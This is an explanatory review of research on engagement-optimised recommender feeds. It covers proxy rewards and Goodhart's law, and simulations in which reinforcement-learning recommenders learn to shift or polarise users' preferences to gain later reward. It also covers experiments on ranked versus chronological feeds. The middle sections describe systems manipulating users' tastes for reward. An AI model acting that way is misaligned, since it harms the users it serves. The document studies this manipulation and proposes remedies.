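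Giving a proxy a small weight may not make it safe either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a program that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the program then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. In the paper's example, rewarding the intermediate step one-twentieth as much keeps the program there permanently, because it can collect the small reward over and over. Browsing is such an intermediate step for someone who opens an app to find a recipe.

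### Goodhart's law

These results are versions of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in the 1990s. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, they work out when the law holds and how much harm it does.

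They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, and they represent optimisation by considering only cases where the proxy exceeds a high threshold. They then ask what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. The answer depends largely on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how common extreme values are in each.

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises. When the two are independent and the goal has twice the variance of the error, the goal rises about two-thirds as much as the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero.

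If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest proxy scores are mostly error. Watch time could behave this way: it may be a fair guide to value for most videos, while a few have enormous totals because people fell asleep with them playing. Selecting harder on the proxy eventually stops helping if the errors are unrelated to the goal, and does harm if the largest errors go with the worst outcomes. In one of the paper's examples of the second, "strong" case, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected value of the goal to about a quarter.

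*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. A platform cannot easily check whether this holds, because it observes only the proxy, not the goal or the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies so that their errors partly cancel out.

### Whether the threat of quitting protects users

In the two-selves model, users quit a platform only once their benefit from it has fallen to zero, and the platform with the longest sessions gives them exactly zero benefit. This limits one defence of engagement rewards, which is that people will leave a platform that makes them worse off. The threat of quitting protects users from a net loss but doesn't secure them any of the benefit.

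*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that chooses between content that earns more now and content that people like better. A user's satisfaction builds up over time and determines how likely they are to stay. Users who leave may come back, but "friction" makes this less likely.

One of their examples has users who stay with a probability of 60% when moderately satisfied and 99% when very satisfied. Suppose each visit earns the app 1 unit and the discount factor is 0.9. The model's formulas then give the app's total discounted revenue from one user:

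| | Moderately satisfied user | Very satisfied user | Gain from satisfying the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who leave come back easily | 6.4 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Users who leave never come back | 2.2 | 9.2 | 7.0 |

If making the user very satisfied costs the app 4 units of revenue at the start, the app benefits from doing so only when users who leave never come back. When users are hard to win back, the app earns less, but its users can be better off. The paper notes that push notifications reduce friction. They can therefore also weaken an app's incentive to satisfy the people who receive them.

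This protection appears only when users are already fairly likely to stay. When users' satisfaction is extremely high or extremely low, the app does best, or very nearly best, by showing whatever earns most, because one more item will hardly change their chance of staying. The protection also depends on the model's assumption that people stay because they are satisfied. If impulse or habit keeps them there, the app has less reason to satisfy them.

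Calvano and colleagues leave open what happens when several apps compete, which Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim study in *Addictive Platforms* (2022). In their model, platforms can make a service more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining it but makes each further minute of attention more rewarding. When attention is scarce, more competition makes services worse, because each platform uses addictiveness to take attention from the others. Culverhouse's *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*, an explainer from Kim's business college, gives intrusive notifications as an example of such tactics. In the model, limits on usage can make platforms less addictive and leave consumers better off, and charging for the service can also reduce addictiveness. These results hold under particular conditions, so they show that competition does not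 always help consumers, but not that it is harmful in general.

A patient platform, which values future visits, has a reason to look after its users, but that is not always enough to protect them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a case where it fails. The platform shows two items at a time, and the user picks one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately, with an average value of 1. Niche items are worth −1 to most people, but a few love them. If one user in 100 is an enthusiast, niche items are worth 99 to that person.

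When shown two popular items, users choose one of them about 84% of the time. Finding an enthusiast and switching to niche items can raise that person's rate only from 84% to nearly 100%, even though that person benefits many times more. The search also reduces engagement from everyone else. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement therefore never shows a niche item, however much the platform values future engagement.

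Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that first shows an item of each kind, then stops showing the niche item to users who don't choose it.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could give its users 50% more benefit with almost no loss of engagement, but a program that maximises engagement would still not make this change. The gain is so large because a tiny group is assumed to benefit enormously, and nearly all of the gain goes to that group. The researchers also simulated other patterns of taste, with a platform that did not know the values in advance. The same conflict appeared in the simulations where few people liked niche items.

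### Whether the reflective self is the modeller's own preference

Critics can object that the "reflective self" is only a name for what researchers think people ought to want. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the real ones, but the mathematics does not require that choice.

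The conclusion still holds if the extra items in a session bring some enjoyment. Suppose this enjoyment is worth half as much as what the user could otherwise do with the time. In the first example, utility at p = 0.8 is then 3 instead of 1, which is still less than the 5 units at p = 0. Longer sessions stop being harmful only if the enjoyment is worth at least as much as the alternative. The disagreement is then about how good the alternative is, and people can judge that for themselves. The results on omitted attributes and niche items don't depend on a reflective self. In the niche model, people always choose what is best for them from what they see.

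Anwar and colleagues reply that no neutral option exists, because a system that follows clicks has also chosen which self to serve. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a click reward avoids that choice, but it does not show that a platform knows what the reflective self wants. They rely on ratings, assuming that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. But ratings, like survey answers, can also reflect what people feel they ought to enjoy.

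Better evidence comes from what people do to restrain themselves, such as the break reminders some users add to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add them as a platform raises engagement, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is making its users worse off. The users themselves would have judged that they were staying too long.

Anwar and colleagues also suggest letting people choose at the start between the proposed system and an engagement-based one. They predict that people would always choose the proposed system because the reflective self would be making the decision. The critics dispute the assumption behind this prediction, but a platform could test the prediction by offering the choice both before and during a session. If people chose differently at the two moments, the designer would still have to decide which choice to follow.

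## How long-horizon learners come to change their users

In the two-selves model, people's preferences are fixed, but a feed can change them. Some tastes bring in more reward than others, so a program that counts future rewards can collect more reward by moving users towards those tastes. Researchers call such a change an induced preference shift.

### When changing the user pays

In an invented example, an app can show a user item X or item Y. Item X earns a reward of 1 each time and leaves the user as they were. Item Y earns only 0.5, but it changes the user's tastes so that every later item earns 1.5. With a discount factor of γ, the totals are

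$$V_X = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_Y = 0.5 + \frac{1.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Y has the higher total whenever γ is above 0.5.

| Discount factor | Always show X | Show Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 149 |

A bandit has a discount factor of 0, so it picks X. A reinforcement learner with a factor of 0.9 picks Y. It needs no concept of taste, because it learns by trial and error that more reward follows when Y comes first. Neither reward total includes the user's own opinion of the change.

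*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives an example from music. A program starts by recommending Band A to a listener who likes Band A. It then learns from other users that fans of Band C listen the most, and may begin steering the listener towards Band C.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a user with two possible states of mind and an action that permanently moves the user from one to the other. If the average reward after the move can be higher than the best average without it, a program with a long enough horizon will make the move. In the example above, these averages are 1.5 and 1. The initial loss of reward only affects how long the horizon has to be. In one of the paper's examples, a man called Bob dislikes conspiracy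 theories, so the program loses 100 points when it shows him the first one. That theory also turns him into a believer, and the program gains 100 points for each later one, so by the third it has gained more than it lost.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. They built a simulation to see whether a program would learn to do it. The program makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds.

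In the simulation, partisan users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

Tampering with a user's tastes could bring more clicks than leaving them alone. If the strong left user's tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing eight right-wing articles first raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. Those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

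The program used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, even though these drew few clicks. It then switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It used no polarising strategy with the centrist, whose clicks polarisation could not increase. The same pattern appeared with four types of user absent from its training.

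The researchers built the polarisation rule into the simulation, so the result shows that a program can find and use such an effect, but not that real feeds do. The tampering also gained little, since a simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had the best click rate earned a similar reward. Even so, the Q-learning program learned the tampering policy each time the researchers retrained it.

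### A penalty on preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect the feed to offer. Some tastes make users' choices more predictable, which lets a recommender get more engagement from those users. The researchers judged the items users chose by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a feed of random items. They treated the last set as the result of "natural" change.

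| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement, but the users' choices had no value when judged by their starting preferences. The short-sighted system also changed users' tastes, though less. The researchers trained the penalised version on all three scores, weighted equally. This kept users much closer to both their starting and their natural preferences. Engagement fell by about 30%, to below even the short-sighted system's level, though the paper calls the loss slight. A company that cares mainly about engagement would have little reason to accept that loss.

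A real platform cannot observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices. A penalised system trained with this model did nearly as well as one given the users' actual preferences, with a combined score of 15.52 compared with 16.05. The method needs a reasonable account of how preferences lead to choices, which the researchers had because they designed the users. They also chose a setting in which changing users' tastes would increase the system's reward.

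### A society that keeps asking for recommendations

A recommender can also gain by changing how people treat each other. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates users who play a prisoner's dilemma with their contacts. Each player gains by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Users tend to copy contacts who are doing well, and they ask the recommender for a replacement when a contact cheats. The engagement reward counts these replacements, while an "aligned" reward counts how many users cooperate at the end.

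The two rewards conflict because cooperators are content with each other and stop asking for new contacts. Programs trained on engagement generally left few cooperators, although about half the users still cooperated in a society of 30.

Carvalho also let recommenders compete in a society of 1,000 users. Training was too slow at that size, so fixed rules replaced the trained programs. The "engagement" recommender suggested people at random, and the aligned one suggested random cooperators. With only the engagement recommender, 6% of users ended up cooperating. When a tenth of users started with the aligned recommender instead, more than half of all users ended up with it and 47% cooperated. This is weak evidence that competition would help on real platforms. A recommender that suggests people at random is easy to compete against, and the simulated users could copy the recommender of a more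 successful neighbour, whereas real users can seldom tell how much a feed has helped someone.

### How short-sighted learners can regain the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that the way people train a program can restore its incentive to change users, even when they set the discount factor to 0 to remove it. They call an incentive "hidden" if the program does not learn a behaviour that would raise its reward. Their test is a game in which a program repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices.

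| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point, much as choosing item Y brings less reward now but more later. A short-sighted program should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

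The researchers then used population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had been cooperating scored well because they benefited from their own earlier choices, so they were more likely to be duplicated. Populations often ended up cooperating, especially when they were large and the replacements were frequent.

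The incentive also returned in some runs without such selection. A program that usually repeats its last choice mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, which gives −0.5. It can then estimate that cooperating is as good as defecting, even if it ignores future rewards. In three of five runs of Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

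In a simulated news site, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and shifted users' interests further. The researchers tried "context swapping", which moved each copy of the learner to a different environment every round so that its choices would benefit another copy. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

Companies may create a similar problem when staff keep whichever ranking formula has the best retention after six months. They could end up selecting a formula that changes users, even if it only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested only automated selection, so this remains a plausible extension of their result.

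### What the remedies assume

No horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A shorter horizon helps if the harmful influence takes many steps or raises reward only after a delay, but Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the feed less tomorrow, so a program with a short horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

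A penalty on preference shift has to be large enough to cancel the gain from the shift. In the example with X and Y, a one-off penalty of 5 for showing Y is enough at a discount factor of 0.9, where Y's advantage is 4. At 0.99 the advantage is 49, so the same penalty is far too small. Subtracting 0.5 from every later reward would work at any discount factor, because it removes the whole benefit of the change. To choose that amount, a designer would have to know the benefit, or at least an upper limit on it.

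The penalty also needs a baseline. Using the person's starting preferences assumes that these were sound and should stay as they are. A program that learned Bob's preferences when he was already a conspiracy theorist, and served only those, would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later changed his mind, the program would push him back toward his old views.

Using natural change as the baseline allows for people developing over time, but someone has to decide how they would have changed without the system. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues approximates this with a random feed, which also influences people. Natural change isn't always good, since people can pick up bad habits without an algorithm.

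*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes ignoring any reward gained through a change in preferences. The method scores each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. At a discount factor of 0.9, Y would then score 0.5 for itself and 9 for everything afterwards, a total of 9.5. X would score 10, so the program would choose X.

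The program may still change people by accident. The method therefore assumes that preferences are "stable", meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since most people can think critically while many sources try to influence them. They also note that experiments generally can't measure the effects the method needs beyond a single step, so designers would need a causal model of their users.

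### Which changes are harmful

Item Y could be a conspiracy video or the dull first lesson of a language course that lets someone enjoy novels in that language for years. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the program cannot use them to tell the two apart. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own examples, noting that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome. Education and therapy, for example, exist partly to change what people want.

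One answer is to find out what people think of the change itself. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that penalties and natural baselines leave this out. A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences, such as wishing to like exercise more. A rule against all influence would fail the people who enjoy having their tastes changed.

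Whether a person approves of being influenced may depend on when someone asks. Bob approves of conspiracy videos afterward because they have changed him. Asking only beforehand avoids this problem, but people often can't judge an education before they have had it. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person would consider the system at least as good as having no system. This rules out Bob's videos, but it can also rule out nearly everything else, because any one version can veto the system. The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

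The right amount of caution probably depends on the product. People take a language course to change, so a fairly loose rule makes sense there. Few people open a video app to have their politics changed, so users would lose little under a strict rule.

### Models of habit and addiction

People also learn from the feed, so they can form habits even when the recommender does not plan ahead. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) models the user as a reinforcement learner and the recommender as a set of bandits. The simulated user acts partly from habit, repeating whatever has been rewarding, and partly by planning, weighing the consequences. Each short visit to the platform has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have bad after-effects.

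The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximised only engagement, users who found most of the content addictive usually ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests. Users who found little of it addictive gradually left the platform. Few in either group settled into moderate use.

The proposed system adds a second bandit, which earns a point when the user declines content and loses one when use is prolonged. This made moderate use more common, but many users eventually left. Letting both bandits learn from every interaction made moderate use more stable and greatly reduced addictive behaviour. The data are synthetic, and "addictive" here describes a pattern of choices in the model, not a diagnosis.

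Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, use records of real behaviour. In the economic theory, past consumption makes present consumption more rewarding. They fit the equation

$$p = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}bC^2 + wCT$$

where C measures the time spent on the current video and T measures earlier viewing in the same session. The score p stands for how much the user likes the video, and combines a predicted chance of a click with the share of the video watched. A positive w means that earlier viewing makes further viewing more rewarding.

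The estimate of w was positive for both 10,000 volunteers and 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Under the model, the "addiction" phase lasted an average of 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for the Kuaishou users before fatigue set in. Records from an online shop showed almost no such pattern.

The effect lasts a few minutes, so "addiction" is a strong word for it. The same pattern could appear because people in the mood for videos watch and finish more of them, or because the app learns what they like during the session. Xu and colleagues did not vary the recommender experimentally, so their data can't separate these explanations.

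### Evidence from deployed systems

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 also relies on models. There is experimental evidence that recommendations can affect people's stated tastes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) cites a 2013 study in which consumers rated a product differently after seeing a system's rating of it. But that effect came from the displayed rating, not from a system that had learned to change people.

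Spotify optimises for a long horizon. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), its system combines a prediction of brief engagement with a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form with each item. The company therefore aims to form habits, which it regards as a source of long-term satisfaction. This approach increased engagement with the app in repeated randomised tests, but that doesn't show whether listeners wanted the habits.

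Full reinforcement learning may also be less common than the amount of research suggests. *RecoMind* (2025) describes moving from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning as costly and risky for companies. But a platform can have some of the same incentive to change its users without full reinforcement learning. Pinterest's ranking model, for example, predicts rewards from later in a visit, and some of those rewards could come from changes in what the user wants.

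Users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who use a platform less to limit the drift in their opinions. Simulations with passive users could therefore overstate how much a system changes people, at least those who notice that they are changing.

Engagement data alone cannot show how often long-horizon systems change their users' tastes, because clicks rise both when a feed matches people's tastes better and when it changes those tastes to suit it. A platform could learn more by randomly assigning people to a short-horizon or a long-horizon system and asking both groups what they want to see, before the test and some months into it.

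## What engagement-ranked feeds do to the people who use them

Most experiments on real feeds compare a feed ranked by predicted engagement with a chronological one. On Twitter, posts in the ranked feed were angrier and more hostile, and people liked its political posts less. But switching people between the two kinds of feed has usually had little or no effect on their political attitudes, and an experiment on X detected no effect on wellbeing. People who stop using Facebook or Instagram feel slightly better on average.

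### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed.

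Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. They said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets in both the engagement-ranked and the chronological feed, so the choice of whom to follow can't by itself explain a difference between the two. The table gives each difference as a multiple of the standard deviation (SD) of ratings in the chronological feed.

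| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
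| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, and among political tweets, they wanted the ranked ones less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The extra time is therefore poor evidence that the feed gave people the political tweets they wanted.

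The ranked feed made readers feel 0.12 SD happier, but it also made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their feeds for retention and people might return more often to something pleasant.

Readers can misjudge what an author feels, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets and got similar results. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. They also had to read every tweet closely enough to answer questions about it, whereas people normally scroll past many tweets.

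Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data to see which accounts gained from the ranking. Twitter owner Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. The ranking may therefore have favoured a style of posting more than a political side. Like the platforms' own tests, the audit can't separate the effect of the engagement reward from that of the rest of the ranking system.

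### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The simulated feed kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's 20 or so tweets, breaking ties at random. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and readers' own feelings differed in the same way.

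The simulated feed was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the opposing side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and the engagement-ranked tweets. A reward built from people's answers could therefore make a feed less hostile but more of an echo chamber.

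One version of the simulation broke ties between tweets with the same score by ranking the less hostile tweet higher, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

Both simulated feeds could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of them from the engagement-ranked feed. A real platform has far more posts. The echo-chamber effect could be weaker there if the pool included more polite tweets from the other side, which people might welcome, or it could be stronger if people used the wider choice to avoid their opponents.

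### Posts that conflict with people's values

People can also judge a feed against their broader values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how much 715 American X users cared about 19 values, including tradition, caring and security. They collected the users' feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to identify the values each post expressed. They then worked out which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in "For You", X's ranked feed.

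The table compares each person's own ordering of the values with the ordering in several sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Promoted by the ranked feed | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the participant | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the participant | 0.41 | 0.28 |
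| Replied to by the participant | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the feed tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched those values less closely. It favoured posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and held back those that expressed caring and dependability. In a second study, the correlation for promoted posts was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

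The weight given to replies could explain part of the mismatch. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. If someone often replies to posts they disagree with, the program predicts more replies to such posts and ranks them higher, so the person sees more of them.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only 6.8% of the recorded responses were replies. At that rate, the analysis of participants' own behaviour, which used 961 responses from 149 people, would include about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues did not vary the weight on replies, and they call for an experiment to test the mechanism. Another possible explanation, which Epstein mentions in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), is that X simply has more right-wing posts.

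According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with than with posts they find palatable. The study's figures for likes and reposts don't support that claim, which applies at most to replies.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave the reply explanation some support after the study appeared. 404 Media quotes Bier as writing that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. Bier added that X had boosted this prediction 15-fold for friends' posts in July 2026 and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The weights that X published in August increase it only fourfold for mutual followers. Bier's account fits the theory, but it is a former executive's description of a product change, not a published experiment.

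### Switching the ranking off

If a ranked feed makes people feel worse about their political opponents, removing the ranking might help. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election.

Switching to a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both. On Facebook, people also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

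The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on policy issues, or in affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. The margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations, so any average effect on these users over the period was small, though small effects could still build up over years.

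*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a related experiment from the same election. For 23,377 Facebook users, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitude, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

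### Switching the ranking on

The Meta experiment only removed ranking. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could also study the effect of adding it, because X let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

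The table compares the people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The effects are in SDs.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant. For example, 25% of people who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

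The accounts people followed may explain why only one of the two switches changed their views. X's ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. People new to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

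Someone who turns the ranking off still follows the accounts it introduced. The same thing could have happened on Facebook and Instagram, where people in the 2020 experiment kept the friends and pages they had acquired under a ranked feed. So finding no effect from switching a feed off doesn't prove that the feed never had one.

Another possible explanation is that the people who switched the ranking on had earlier chosen to do without it, so they may react differently from other users. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex and education did not remove the difference between the two groups, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The political shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. It reflects what X promoted in 2023, and a feed that promoted both sides equally might not move average opinion.

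### Leaving the platform

The clearest evidence that social media affects general mood comes from experiments in which people leave a platform. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) compared people who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with a control group that deactivated theirs for only the first of those weeks. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks*.

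Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) compared with the control group, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The larger effect would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, the Facebook gain seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25, but these differences need a separate test.

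Northeastern University lists several limits. The study relied on self-reports, people dropped out at different rates in the two groups, and leaving might have a different effect outside an election season or over a longer period. Participants also knew whether they had left, so their expectations could have influenced their answers.

Other experiments have found effects of a similar size. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports on people who deactivated Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Across this experiment and earlier ones, wellbeing rose by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. But people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

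Asking people to cut down has worked less well. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults, some of whom were told to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority exceeded the limit, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of the instruction than about the effect of using social media less. Most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* describes a planned two-week experiment in 23 countries.

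Leaving a platform removes friends' news, adverts, notifications and the habit of checking a phone, as well as the ranking. The gain could come from any of these, so it does not measure the effect of the engagement reward. The experiment on X isolates the ranking better, but it is less precise. Its published p-values imply that switching the ranking on could have reduced wellbeing by as much as 0.10 SD or improved it slightly. For people who switched the ranking off, the data are consistent with a gain of up to about 0.03 SD. Ranking could therefore account for some of the harm, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

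### Why angrier posts may not mean unhappier people

These results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. The Facebook, Instagram and X experiments measured general attitudes after weeks of ordinary use. Someone can be annoyed by several posts in an evening and still have the same opinions and satisfaction with life a month later.

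The size of an SD also depends on the outcome. An effect of 0.27 SD on anger is relative to how much readers' reactions vary between tweets, while an effect of 0.06 SD on emotional state is relative to how much people differ from one another. The effect on anger is therefore not necessarily more than four times as important, even though the number is more than four times as large. A small lasting change in mood could matter more to someone than many brief flashes of anger.

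Political posts are only a small part of what people see on Facebook, which limits how much changing them can affect an average user's attitudes. A more targeted change may have a larger effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed changed how people felt about the other party.

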